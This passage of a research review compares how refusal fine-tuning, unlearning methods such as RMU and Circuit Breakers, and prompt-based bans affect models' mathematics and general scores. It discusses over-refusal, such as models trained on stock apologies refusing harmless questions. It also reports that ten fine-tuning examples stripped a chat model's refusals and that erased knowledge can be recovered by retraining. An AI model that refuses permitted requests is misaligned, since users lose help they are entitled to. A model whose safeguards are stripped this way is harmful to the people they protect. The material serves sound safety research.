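The formula suggests a remedy, which is to remove the part of the ban step that works against mathematics:

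new ban step = ban step − [min(0, ban step · mathematics step) / |mathematics step|²] × mathematics step

In the example, (3, −1) becomes (3, 0), which still teaches most of the ban and no longer pushes the second weight the wrong way. Sun and colleagues mix safety examples with mathematics, programming and harmless requests during training to compute both steps. They report that models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters became safer and kept their general reasoning ability. The method protects only the skills that the mixed-in examples represent, so if the shop includes only discounts, geometry is not protected.

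A simpler remedy is to penalize any change to the original weights. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025) compared such a penalty with their own method in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*. They trained a small image classifier on six new sets of images and measured its accuracy on the original set, which was 69.8% before the new training.

| Training method | Accuracy on the original images | Accuracy on the new images |
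|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.6% | 89.1% |
| Penalty for moving the weights | 34.8% | 88.1% |
| Reweighted examples | 65.2% | 83.9% |

Sanyal and colleagues' method gives more weight to examples on which the original model already has a low loss. Each example's weight is exp(−loss/τ), where the loss is the original model's loss on that example and τ is the median loss in the dataset. An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with three times the median gets 0.05. When they trained the language model Gemma 2 2B on mathematics, reweighting preserved 5.4 points more accuracy on general tests than ordinary fine-tuning did, but scored 0.8 points lower on GSM8K.

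This method would give the lowest weights to the examples that teach the chatbot to steer away from Prime Sport, because the original model is unlikely to give such answers. The owner might therefore preserve the chatbot's arithmetic mainly by teaching it less of the ban. Nobody has tested this on a topic ban, and Sanyal and colleagues' language experiment went in the opposite direction, from general ability toward mathematics.

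### Lost ability or unused ability?

A model that scores low after fine-tuning may still know how to calculate. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that a model can keep its knowledge but stop applying it to the task. They call the ability to apply that knowledge "task alignment".

To separate the two, they trained a language model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, with details such as each person's birthday, university and employer. They taught it to answer questions about those people, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

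Zheng and colleagues then briefly retrained the damaged model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining didn't reveal the answers to the test questions, so the model could get them right only if it still knew the facts. It scored nearly 100%, and even at the end of training on the new people, retraining could bring its score back to 96%. The model still had nearly all the knowledge it seemed to have forgotten, but was failing to use it.

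They found the same pattern in safety training. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that taught it to obey every instruction lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to zero. Training it on ten examples of refusals restored the rate to about 99%.

Mixing in some of the old data during training prevented much of the decline in the biography experiment. When no old data was available, freezing the layers closest to the input worked best, raising accuracy on old tasks from 11% to 44%. The other methods tested reached at most 22%.

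Recalling a birthday is much simpler than solving a competition problem, so the experiment doesn't show that lost mathematics scores are equally recoverable. But some of Zhang and colleagues' results fit the idea. A general loss of reasoning ability should lower both mathematics and programming scores. After training on bare refusals, however, their 32B model fell by 40 points on MATH-500 while improving slightly on programming problems, from 56.6% to 58.4%. Qwen3-14B lost only 1.8 points on MATH-500 but fell from 63.9% to 25.9% on programming.

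The models may have learned to leave the scratchpad empty, as it was in every bare refusal, and sometimes done so on problems that needed working. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The shop's owner could check by comparing how much working the chatbot wrote before and after training. If it has stopped writing steps, a little more training on worked problems might restore its score. If it writes as many steps as before but gets them wrong, the training has probably damaged more than its habit of writing them out.

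Teaching a model to refuse may also take much less data than developers use. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make a reasoning model refuse harmful requests, and a shorter training run gives the weights less chance to change. But Zhang and colleagues found that training on 1,000 examples made a model much harder to trick into giving harmful answers than training on 100 did. A shop that only wants to stop its chatbot from recommending a rival has less need to defend against determined attackers.

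### Refusing too much after training

Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse questions that merely resemble forbidden ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 150 harmless questions from XSTest that were written to sound alarming. When they trained their 7B model without harmless examples, it refused up to 54.7% of the questions. When they added 100 harmless examples to the 1,000 safety examples, it refused 6.7–12%. The share of attacks that got a harmful answer rose only from 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3%.

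The remedy may work somewhat less well in practice than in this test, because the 100 training examples also came from XSTest. A shop could still copy the idea by adding dice problems with full solutions to the data it uses to train the model to avoid gambling. It would have to keep those problems out of its test set.

A mathematics benchmark would not measure most of this damage. The 7B model that other researchers trained on STAR-1 refused 34% of the harmless XSTest questions, but its MATH-500 score was only 2.6 points below the original model's.

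The wording of the training answers also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split typical safety answers into a refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason that follows it. They trained copies of four models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only what the safety answers contained. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained on both parts refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the copy trained on reasons alone gave instructions.

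| Safety answers used to train Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Harmful requests answered (two tests) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and reason | 39% | 2%, 2% | 56.6% |
| Refusal only | 48% | 3%, 2% | 56.0% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2%, 6% | 57.0% |

When the reasons named the requested action instead of using the phrase "such a request", the model answered 80% of the harmless questions. Mistral-7B improved similarly, from 49% after training on both parts to 75% after training on reasons alone. Training on reasons alone made Llama slightly more likely to answer harmful requests on one of the two tests, and Mistral on both.

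Llama's GSM8K scores barely depended on the wording. Mistral scored 35.4% after training on reasons alone and 31.2% after training on refusals alone. That gap is larger than chance would usually produce, but each score comes from a single training run. Kim and Kim started from base models and compared only versions with safety training, so these scores don't show whether safety training lowered accuracy.

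Part of the problem is repetition. When Kim and Kim began every reason with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 44% of the harmless questions, although that phrase is not a refusal. When they used 15 different wordings of the refusal, it answered 55%. A model trained to give the same opening after every forbidden request seems to link that opening to superficial features of the request, such as single words.

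To test this, Kim and Kim chose five words, including "money" and "shoot", and trained a version of the model for each. They added the refusal only to the roughly 51 training answers whose requests contained that version's word. The version with refusals for "shoot" answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word, compared with 88% for a model trained on reasons alone. For "money", the figures were 36% and 60%, but the four versions with refusals for other words also dropped to 42% on those questions. With 50 questions per word, the difference between 42% and 36% is only three questions.

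If every training answer about gambling begins with the same apology, the chatbot may learn to apologize whenever "casino" appears, even in a harmless arithmetic problem. Kim and Kim's results support using refusals that give a reason, name what the customer asked for and vary in wording.

Developers can also repair a model that already refuses too much. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, collected about 16,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous. They tested 29 models on 1,100 of them, and GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully answered fewer than half. Those results overstate how often customers would be refused, because the researchers kept only requests that at least one model had refused. The other 15,000 came with model answers that explain the safe reading of the request and then help with it. Fine-tuning on these answers substantially reduced unnecessary refusals without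 harming general language ability. A similar set for the shop would pair questions about odds, dice and prize draws with complete solutions. It might need only a few hundred examples, because it would cover one topic instead of 44.

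## Does erasing a topic damage other abilities?

A chatbot trained to refuse questions about gambling still retains information about how betting odds work, and a cleverly worded request may get it to explain them. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself, so that the model can't answer however the request is worded. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as its advantage over teaching a model to refuse. Developers mainly want to use unlearning to remove copyrighted text, personal data, and knowledge about weapons and hacking. It deliberately causes the kind of forgetting that ordinary fine-tuning can cause by accident.

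Unlearning would be an odd choice for the shop, because a customer who asked about Prime Sport might get repetitive text instead of a polite change of subject. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) asked small Llama models 400 questions about erased material, and the models never declined to answer. The answers stayed mostly coherent with a standard unlearning method, but when the researchers applied their own addition at full strength, the most frequent four-word sequence made up 47% of the text.

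The developer also has to decide how much to erase. In *Forgetting-MarI*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) imagine a model trained on two newspapers' articles about the same event, when the developer has permission to use only one of them. The developer could erase only what the unauthorized article added, such as its phrasing, or everything in it, including facts that the other paper also reported. Xu and colleagues favor erasing only what the article added. They say that most methods try to erase everything in the text and use a second, opposing goal to limit the harm.

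### One method, step by step

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works this way. As Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, the developer needs two collections of text. The forget set contains the knowledge to erase, such as papers on dangerous viruses. The retain set stands for everything the model should keep, and is often just a sample of Wikipedia. The developer then picks one layer in the middle of the network and a random vector u, and trains the model to minimize

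loss = average over forget set of |M(x) − c × u|² + γ × average over retain set of |M(x) − M₀(x)|²

Here M(x) is the layer's activations for text x, M₀(x) is the same layer's activations in the original model, c sets the size of the random target, and γ sets the weight given to the retain set.

Suppose the layer had only two activations, and a sentence about viruses produced (3, 1). If c × u is (6, 8), the forget term is 3² + 7² = 58. Training changes the weights until such sentences produce something near (6, 8), which carries no useful information for the later layers. If a sentence from the retain set used to produce (2, 4) and now produces (2, 5), the second term is 1, and training pushes the activations back toward (2, 4). The loss does not reward refusals, and it protects arithmetic only if the retain set includes text that exercises it.

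Researchers often test whether erasure worked with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with biological or cyber attacks, on which guessing scores 25%. RMU lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek from 61.8% to 30.7%. But a judge model found that 19.7% of its scratchpads still contained relevant information, so the erasure was incomplete.

### Why damage should be worst near the topic

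Making a virus more dangerous and designing a vaccine require much of the same biology. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, says the two topics also share vocabulary, so a model's early and middle layers represent them similarly. A weight change that disrupts the model's representation of one will tend to disrupt its representation of the other.

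*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) illustrates the problem with a simpler fact. Training can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" by removing that fact or by damaging the model's knowledge of what a capital is. Sondej and Yang compared the weight change that erases this fact with the changes that would erase others, using the product of two training steps described in the previous section, scaled to ignore their lengths. The overlap was 84% for the capital of Spain and about 8% for the fact that diamond contains carbon. These figures are predictions of damage based on the direction of a training step, not measured drops in accuracy.

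By this reasoning, erasing virology should be fairly unlikely to damage a model's arithmetic, but the risk should be much higher with gambling, because odds and expected winnings are mathematical.

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far the damage from erasing text spreads. They made 100 forget sets, each containing 50 Wikipedia passages on one of ten topics, and erased each set from a fresh copy of a model. They then tested the copy on the erased passages, other passages on the same topic, and passages on the other topics. Their main measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. They also wrote a multiple-choice quiz for one combination of model and method, Llama-3.1-8B with gradient ascent, which trains the model to assign lower probability to the forget set.

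| Material tested | Perplexity, relative to the original model | Quiz score before | Quiz score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased passages | 5.20× | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.80× | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | 2.42× | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Average perplexity fell with distance from the erased passages in all six combinations of model and method. Quiz scores, however, fell by 3.6 points on the same topic and 2.9 points on other topics, so the damage was only slightly less outside the topic. Gradient ascent uses no retain set and is unusually destructive. The other two methods raised perplexity on the erased passages themselves by only 5 to 65%. None of the tests involved mathematics.

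Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before erasing anything. They measured spillover by dividing the logarithm of the perplexity ratio for the tested texts by the same logarithm for the erased texts, so 0 means no spillover and 1 means equal damage. Based on the averages in the table, this measure is about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics. A statistical model given only the texts explained 82% of the variation in the measure for topics left out of its training, and 71% at best on a separate held-out topic. The most useful predictors were how close the two sets of texts were in meaning, length and vocabulary. A developer who planned to erase gambling could compare the forget set with GSM8K in the same way, although nobody has checked whether the prediction works for mathematics.

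### What happens to mathematics scores

Tang and Khanna report GSM8K scores for two models that had already unlearned something. The one trained with a standard method called SimNPO scored 64.4%, and the one trained with SimNPO plus their addition scored 65.4%, a difference of about half a standard error. They don't report the original model's score, so both could be well below it. In another experiment, where they erased cybersecurity knowledge from a different model, the same two methods lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.6% and 52.2%.

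Zhu and colleagues do compare with the original. They erased knowledge about biological weapons from two models, using RMU and two other methods, representation rerouting (RR) and erasure of language memory (ELM). These are the results with a forget set that experts had compiled:

| Model | Method | WMDP (biology) | GSM8K | College biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 67.5% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 59.6% |
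| | RMU | 30.9% | 48.6% | 60.4% | 56.9% |
| | RR | 28.0% | 48.7% | 69.7% | 59.4% |
| | ELM | 32.3% | 41.6% | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 71.0% | 75.3% | 74.3% | 63.8% |
| | RMU | 27.8% | 66.4% | 72.7% | 59.7% |
| | RR | 29.2% | 71.3% | 57.6% | 53.7% |
| | ELM | 56.7% | 72.3% | 68.8% | 60.9% |

GSM8K scores fell in all six cases, by 4.6 points on average, while college biology scores fell by 11.0. That fits the idea that erasing a topic does less damage to subjects further from it, but Llama-3-8B with RMU lost 8.9 points on GSM8K and only 1.6 on biology. The losses may be larger in practice, because Zhu and colleagues tried many settings and kept the best three for each case, using GSM8K as one of the tests to choose them.

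The choice of forget set can matter more than the method. When Zhu and colleagues used RMU to erase cybersecurity from Mistral-7B with an expert forget set, its GSM8K score fell by 2 points, to 48.2%. With a set that other researchers had assembled and filtered more crudely, it fell to 4.5%. The MMLU score was 59.7% in both cases, slightly above the original. With the same crude set, Llama-3-8B fell from 75.3% to 1.8% on GSM8K, but by only 5 points on MMLU. MMLU scores probably held up better because the test usually requires no written solution.

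Wang, Fan and colleagues found the same mismatch in reasoning models. They tested RMU and their extension of it, R²MU, which also erases hazardous reasoning from the scratchpad. The full version of R²MU adds worked mathematics solutions to the material the model must keep.

| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 33.3% | 86.0% | 53.0% |
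| | RMU | 26.0% | 86.4% | 46.0% |
| | R²MU without the mathematics | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| | R²MU | 33.3% | 84.2% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 53.3% | 93.8% | 73.4% |
| | RMU | 33.3% | 72.9% | 68.2% |
| | R²MU without the mathematics | 6.7% | 26.2% | 68.2% |
| | R²MU | 50.0% | 91.0% | 68.4% |

Plain RMU lowered the larger model's MATH-500 score by 21 points and left the smaller model's unchanged, though the smaller model lost more on MMLU. R²MU without the worked solutions left the smaller model unable to solve any of the problems, while its MMLU score was within half a point of its score under plain RMU. Adding the solutions restored nearly all of the smaller model's mathematics score but barely improved its MMLU score, so the recovery seems to reflect what the researchers chose to protect and is little evidence about other skills.

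The recovery may not carry over to other kinds of model either. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested models that handle images as well as text. Every method that changed the weights lowered their reasoning scores on every part of the test. R²MU severely damaged the models, which often just repeated words such as "wait".

### Lost knowledge that benchmarks miss

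A model can also lose knowledge that standard benchmarks don't cover. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) define such a "knowledge hole" as a sensible question that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forget set doesn't contain the answer. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to questions about images and also counts needless refusals.

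Ko and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model after RMU had erased its knowledge of hazardous biology. They had a language model write harmless questions around keywords from the forget set, then removed any that the forget set could answer, which left 105. Another model rated the answers from 1 to 10. The average fell from 7.8 for the original model to 4.5 for the unlearned one. The lowest rating went to 45.7% of the unlearned model's answers, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish, and to none of the original's. The unlearned model couldn't coherently explain how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. Unlearning lowered the model's MMLU score only from 58.5% to 57.4%.

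The paper's headline figure is that up to 98.7% of test questions got such answers. However, Ko and colleagues trained a model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail, and then kept the ones it failed. The figure shows that many such questions exist, but not that users would often ask them. The 45.7% is a fairer estimate because the researchers wrote those questions without looking at the unlearned model's answers, but it applies only to questions close to the topic.

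The failures were hard to repair. With a different unlearning method, Ko and colleagues retrained the model on the questions it had failed. Its average rating on harmless questions near the topic rose from 3.5 to 7.5, but the share of harmful answers rose from zero to 10%, and a new search still found many failures. They also added failed questions to the retain set and erased the topic again from the start. Over three rounds, the share of answers near the topic that received the lowest rating went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%.

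An unchanged GSM8K score therefore shows only that the model can still read a short problem, carry out the steps and write them down. That rules out a collapse like Mistral-7B's, but the model may still have lost the ability to explain a vaccine, or kept the knowledge it was supposed to lose. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) provides an extreme case, using a method that keeps one chosen ability and erases the rest. When that ability was mathematics, four models scored higher on GSM8K and MATH than before, but the sample outputs printed alongside those results are strings of unrelated words.

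### Do more selective methods save more?

Sondej and Yang try to erase only what is specific to a fact. Before each weight change, their method, CIR, finds patterns in the model's activations and gradients that many texts share, and removes them from the calculation of that change. If the fact is that Paris is the capital of France, what remains should concern Paris more than the idea of a capital. They erased biological and cybersecurity facts from Llama-3.1-8B, then tried to bring them back by retraining the model on related facts. They report that after the retraining, accuracy on the erased facts had fallen more than 30 times as much as with the best rival method, while general performance was disrupted 30 times less.

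The second figure, a factor of 30, is the ratio of two limits that the researchers set, though CIR's advantage is real. They stopped CIR when the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but let the rival methods continue to 3%, because at 0.1% none of the rivals had lowered accuracy on the hazardous facts by more than a point. Sondej and Yang ran no mathematics test. They also erased fewer than 300 facts, and expect that making a model safe in these fields would require erasing orders of magnitude more.

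Ronchetti's method protects the neighborhood of the topic directly. It runs harmless questions from the same field through the model, records the main directions of the activations, and allows only weight changes at right angles to them. An activation that lies entirely along the protected directions then passes through the edited layer exactly as before. The table gives results for the version that uses fine-tuning, after training on hazardous cybersecurity texts:

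| Model | Harmless requests answered, after | MMLU, before and after | WMDP (cyber), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 57.1% → 56.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 73.9% → 72.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 58.0% → 58.2% | 42.7% → 42.1% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 99.8% | 52.4% → 32.3% | 38.4% → 28.1% |

The second column, which Ronchetti calls accuracy, measures whether the model complied with a request, not whether its answer was right. Granite-4.2-3B kept 99.8% on this measure but lost 20 points on MMLU.

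The three models that kept their MMLU scores also kept almost all of their hazardous knowledge. But Qwen3.5-4B complied with only 3.9% of hazardous requests, down from 22.5%, and Ronchetti concludes that the method mostly steers a model toward refusing. For those three models, the method is closer to training them to avoid a topic than to erasing what they know about it. Ronchetti didn't test mathematics. The guarantee covers only the directions involved in the harmless questions, and arithmetic may depend on others.

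## Which costs more, prompting or fine-tuning?

A safety reminder in the prompt lowered one small model's MATH-500 score by 18 points, while editing another model to refuse questions about crime lowered its GSM8K score by about one point. We can't conclude from these results that prompting lowers scores more, because the models, benchmarks and bans all differed. Comparing the two methods requires testing both on the same model, which few researchers have done.

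### Six ways to restrict one model

Yunis and colleagues compared the most methods. They confined the chat model Mistral-7B to a few chosen tasks, which a system prompt named, along with the sentence "I cannot answer that" for all other requests. They tested this prompt alone and with each of five additions:

- supervised fine-tuning on 2,048 permitted requests with reference answers and 2,048 forbidden ones with refusals
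- DPO on the same kinds of request, with the reference answer marked as better for permitted requests and the refusal for forbidden ones
- a small classifier that reads the model's activations and decides whether it should answer, without changing the model
- Circuit Breakers, a kind of fine-tuning that keeps the activations for permitted requests close to the original and turns those for forbidden requests at right angles to it, so that the model often writes repetitive nonsense instead of an answer
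- supervised fine-tuning followed by Circuit Breakers

In the "Math and Programming" setting, the model was allowed to solve GSM8K problems and work out the result of a described function. It had to refuse six other kinds of task, such as summarizing news. The researchers also tested it on two kinds of forbidden request that the training didn't include: general questions and everyday requests such as recipes.

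| Method | Permitted requests refused | Forbidden requests refused | Forbidden requests of new kinds refused | Score on permitted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 16% | 33% | 28% | 0.15 |
| Prompt, supervised fine-tuning | 0% | 99% | 52% | 0.26 |
| Prompt, DPO | 1% | 100% | 78% | 0.23 |
| Prompt, classifier | 4% | 100% | 93% | – |
| Prompt, Circuit Breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% | 0.14 |
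| Prompt, both kinds of fine-tuning | 26% | 100% | 64% | 0.27 |

With the prompt alone, the model refused about a sixth of the permitted requests and answered two-thirds of the forbidden ones. Probably few of the wrong refusals were on GSM8K. If the spread reported by Yunis and colleagues is the standard deviation between the two permitted tasks, the model refused about 31% of one and almost none of the other. In a separate experiment, a similar prompt led to many refusals on the function problems.

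They also reversed the roles in "Classification and Generation", permitting the six other kinds of task and forbidding GSM8K and the function problems.

| Method | Permitted requests refused | Forbidden requests refused | Forbidden requests of new kinds refused | Score on permitted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 10% | 70% | 42% | 0.25 |
| Prompt, supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% | 0.46 |
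| Prompt, DPO | 1% | 100% | 54% | 0.21 |
| Prompt, classifier | 19% | 100% | 91% | – |
| Prompt, Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% | 0.25 |
| Prompt, both kinds of fine-tuning | 7% | 100% | 54% | 0.46 |

Here the model was less likely to refuse new kinds of forbidden request after supervised fine-tuning than with the prompt alone. The training data included only two kinds of request to refuse. In other experiments, supervised fine-tuning worked much better when the forbidden examples were more varied.

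A program detected the refusals by looking for words such as "cannot" and "sorry" in the first 30 characters of an answer. For Circuit Breakers, it also looked for repeated text. Yunis and colleagues tuned these rules until the results almost always matched human judgment on small samples.

### Why fine-tuning seemed to improve the answers

Supervised fine-tuning raised the score on the mathematics and programming tasks from 0.15 to 0.26. This doesn't show that the model got better at mathematics, because the training included reference answers to the permitted kinds of problem, which the model with only a prompt didn't have.

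The scoring method, Rouge-L, also favored the fine-tuned model. It measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with the reference. Suppose the reference is "15% of 240 is 36, so the shoes cost 204 dollars." The wrong answer "15% of 240 is 34, so the shoes cost 206 dollars" scores about 0.8, while the correct answer "240 × 0.85 = 204" scores less than 0.3. A model that has learned to write like the reference solutions can therefore score higher without solving more problems. Yunis and colleagues call the score a rough proxy, because they mainly wanted to study refusals.

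Circuit Breakers give a fairer comparison because the training aims to preserve the model's activations on permitted requests and doesn't teach the model to copy reference answers. In the mathematics setting, the model went from refusing 33% of forbidden requests to refusing 100%, while its task score hardly changed. Fine-tuning can therefore enforce a restriction far better than a prompt without much further loss on permitted tasks. However, the training explicitly protected those tasks. A topic ban permits almost everything, so the shop would have to protect a much wider range of requests.

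All six conditions included the system prompt, so the study can't measure how much the prompt lowered the scores. Measuring that would require the four-condition design, which also tests both models without a ban.

In "Classification and Generation", a model that refuses every GSM8K problem has an accuracy of zero on GSM8K, which is what the developer wanted. A lower benchmark score is a regression only if the developer meant the model to keep doing that task.

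### Forgetting by prompt and by training

Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, tried to make models forget 30 real people, one at a time. In one condition, they prompted the model to answer "as if you never knew about it". In another, they trained it with gradient ascent on text about the person.

They also tested their own method, which prompts the model for facts about the person, such as a birthplace, and for longer descriptions, then trains the model to make those texts less probable. The version in the table uses negative preference optimization, a gentler alternative to gradient ascent.

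The test included only facts that the original model knew, so that model scores 100% by definition. The general score averages seven tests of language, common sense and science, none on mathematics.

| Model | Method | Facts about the person still recalled | Facts about other people still recalled | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 100% | 100% | 62.2 |
| | Prompt | 80.4% | 84.4% | 59.8 |
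| | Gradient ascent | 0% | 12.4% | 45.0 |
| | Their method | 0% | 84.5% | 59.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 100% | 100% | 57.6 |
| | Prompt | 86.1% | 87.1% | 58.4 |
| | Gradient ascent | 0% | 20.6% | 43.0 |
| | Their method | 0% | 76.8% | 55.4 |

The prompt preserved far more general ability than gradient ascent, but the models still recalled at least 80% of what they were supposed to forget. They also forgot almost as much about other people. When Llama filled in missing names in Wikipedia passages, the prompt lowered its accuracy to 33.5% for the person it was supposed to forget and 31.0% for others.

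Yamashita and colleagues stopped training at the first checkpoint where the model could no longer recall the person's name or facts about them, so their training results are for complete forgetting. Mistral lost 17 points with gradient ascent and 2.3 points with their own method. The prompt lowered its score by 2.4 points but produced very little forgetting. On this model, their method was clearly better than the prompt, though gradient ascent did far more damage.

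Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) also tested word blocking in an older study, *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on news articles and then tried to stop it from reciting them. They measured success by win rate, the probability that a method's output resembles the article less than the output of another randomly chosen method does.

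| Method | Win rate | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 35.3% | 4.7 |
| System prompt | 54.1% | 34.0% | 4.4 |
| Blocking copied word sequences | 24.8% | 35.3% | 4.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3% | 27.9% | 3.3 |
| Preference-based unlearning | 66.2% | 33.1% | 2.4 |

The prompt beat gradient ascent on all three measures. Preference-based unlearning prevented more copying than the prompt and had almost the same MMLU score, but it cut the MT-Bench rating for written answers nearly in half. Blocking did no measurable harm to general ability but prevented little copying, because the model's output often passed the exact-match check with a small misspelling or an extra space.

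### Showing the rules only when they matter

In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) add refusal rules only when a question seems related to a forbidden topic, rather than putting a ban before every question.

A language model first writes a rule for each group of forbidden example questions with similar meanings. When a new question arrives, a program measures how close its meaning is to the nearest group. If the question is far from that group, the model answers without seeing any rules. Otherwise, the program puts the three closest rules in the prompt, and the model writes an answer and a verdict on whether a rule applies. If the model decides that one does, the user gets a refusal.

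Pan and Wang compared this with five kinds of fine-tuning. They removed hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry one after another. These are some of the results for Qwen3-14B, on tests where guessing scores 25%:

| Method | Hazardous biology (WMDP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.5% | 23.9% |
| Negative preference optimization | 26.3% | 25.1% |
| RMU | 46.1% | 59.9% |
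| O³, designed for repeated requests | 25.6% | 61.9% |
| Rules in the prompt | 28.9% | 73.3% |

Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization lowered the model's scores on both tests to the level of random guessing, so the low biology scores show general damage rather than selective forgetting. The rules lowered the biology score almost as much but lowered the MMLU score by only 1.4 points.

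Wrong refusals can account for all of that loss. The model refused 91% of the biology questions but still scored 28.9%, so Pan and Wang must have scored refusals roughly as random guesses. It also refused 2.8% of the MMLU questions. Replacing those answers with guesses would lower the score by 0.028 × (74.7 − 25), or 1.4 points.

In a version where the model only decided whether to refuse, it wrongly refused 27.4% of MMLU questions when the rules accompanied every question, but only 3.1% with the gate, which keeps rules away from unrelated questions. The shop could use the same approach. A question about a 15% discount is unrelated to gambling, so the chatbot would answer it without the ban in its prompt, though a dice problem might still trigger the rule.

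Pan and Wang's fine-tuning results may be unusually bad. RMU lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score by 34 points in their study, but by only 4 when Zhu and colleagues erased biology alone. Pan and Wang put the model through three rounds of erasure, and Zhu and colleagues also chose more favorable settings. Pan and Wang did not test mathematics separately.

### Temporary and permanent costs

A small drop in scores from fine-tuning can matter more than a larger drop from a prompt, because fine-tuning affects every use of the changed model, while a prompt's effect ends when the developer deletes it. Pan and Wang's rules are as easy to remove as any prompt, though the forbidden knowledge stays in the model's weights.

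Suppose the shop uses one model for both its chatbot and its bookkeeping, and only the chatbot needs the ban. In the invented GSM8K scores above, the prompt lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and fine-tuning lowered it by 0.4. If a quarter of all requests go to the chatbot, the prompt lowers average accuracy by 0.2 points, while fine-tuning still lowers it by 0.4 because it affects every request. The prompt lowers average accuracy less than fine-tuning does as long as the chatbot handles fewer than half the requests. The shop could keep fine-tuning from affecting bookkeeping by using a removable adapter and attaching it only for the chatbot.

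When the shop gets another rival, the owner can add its name to the prompt, but a model trained to avoid particular names needs more training, which may do further damage. When Pan and Wang added 20 sets of rules one after another, refusal rates for the earlier sets changed by no more than 2 percentage points.

A developer can instead train a model to obey whatever ban appears in the prompt, as Castricato and colleagues did for bans on rival brands. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that a prompt with examples wasn't enough to make models without this kind of training follow complex safety rules, which is an argument for the training. It permanently changes the model, but the developer can still lift the ban by editing the prompt.

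Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to follow the higher-priority instruction when, for example, a user's message conflicts with the system prompt. The training covered about 20 kinds of rule, including one to avoid competitors. A second model wrote messages designed to make GPT-5 mini break the rules, and a program checked GPT-5 mini's replies. Some requests only looked forbidden, and refusing those counted as a failure.

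The average score on 16 tests of obedience rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 93% to 94%, and the score on graduate-level science stayed at 83%. This training is closer to the shop's case than Kasliwal and colleagues' refusal edits, because it included a rule about competitors and left the prompt to specify what was banned. But a loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed on 30 AIME problems, and Guo and colleagues don't mention including a ban in the AIME prompts.

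The training did make GPT-5 mini worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for user preference fell from 46% to 40%. The shop would get weaker responses even in conversations where nobody mentions a rival.

### Comparing methods that enforce the ban equally well

Comparing accuracy alone favors methods that hardly work, because an instruction that the model ignores may not lower its scores. The table therefore shows enforcement beside the scores, with a dash where the researchers published no figure. "Ban enforced" means forbidden requests refused in Yunis and colleagues and in Pan and Wang, facts withheld in Yamashita and colleagues, and average obedience in Guo and colleagues.

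| Study and model | Method | Ban enforced | General score | General score of the original model | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yunis and colleagues, Mistral-7B | Prompt | 33% | 0.15 | – | – |
| | Prompt, Circuit Breakers | 100% | 0.14 | – | – |
| Yamashita and colleagues, Mistral-7B | Prompt | 20% | 59.8 | 62.2 | – |
| | Gradient ascent | 100% | 45.0 | 62.2 | – |
| | Their method | 100% | 59.9 | 62.2 | – |
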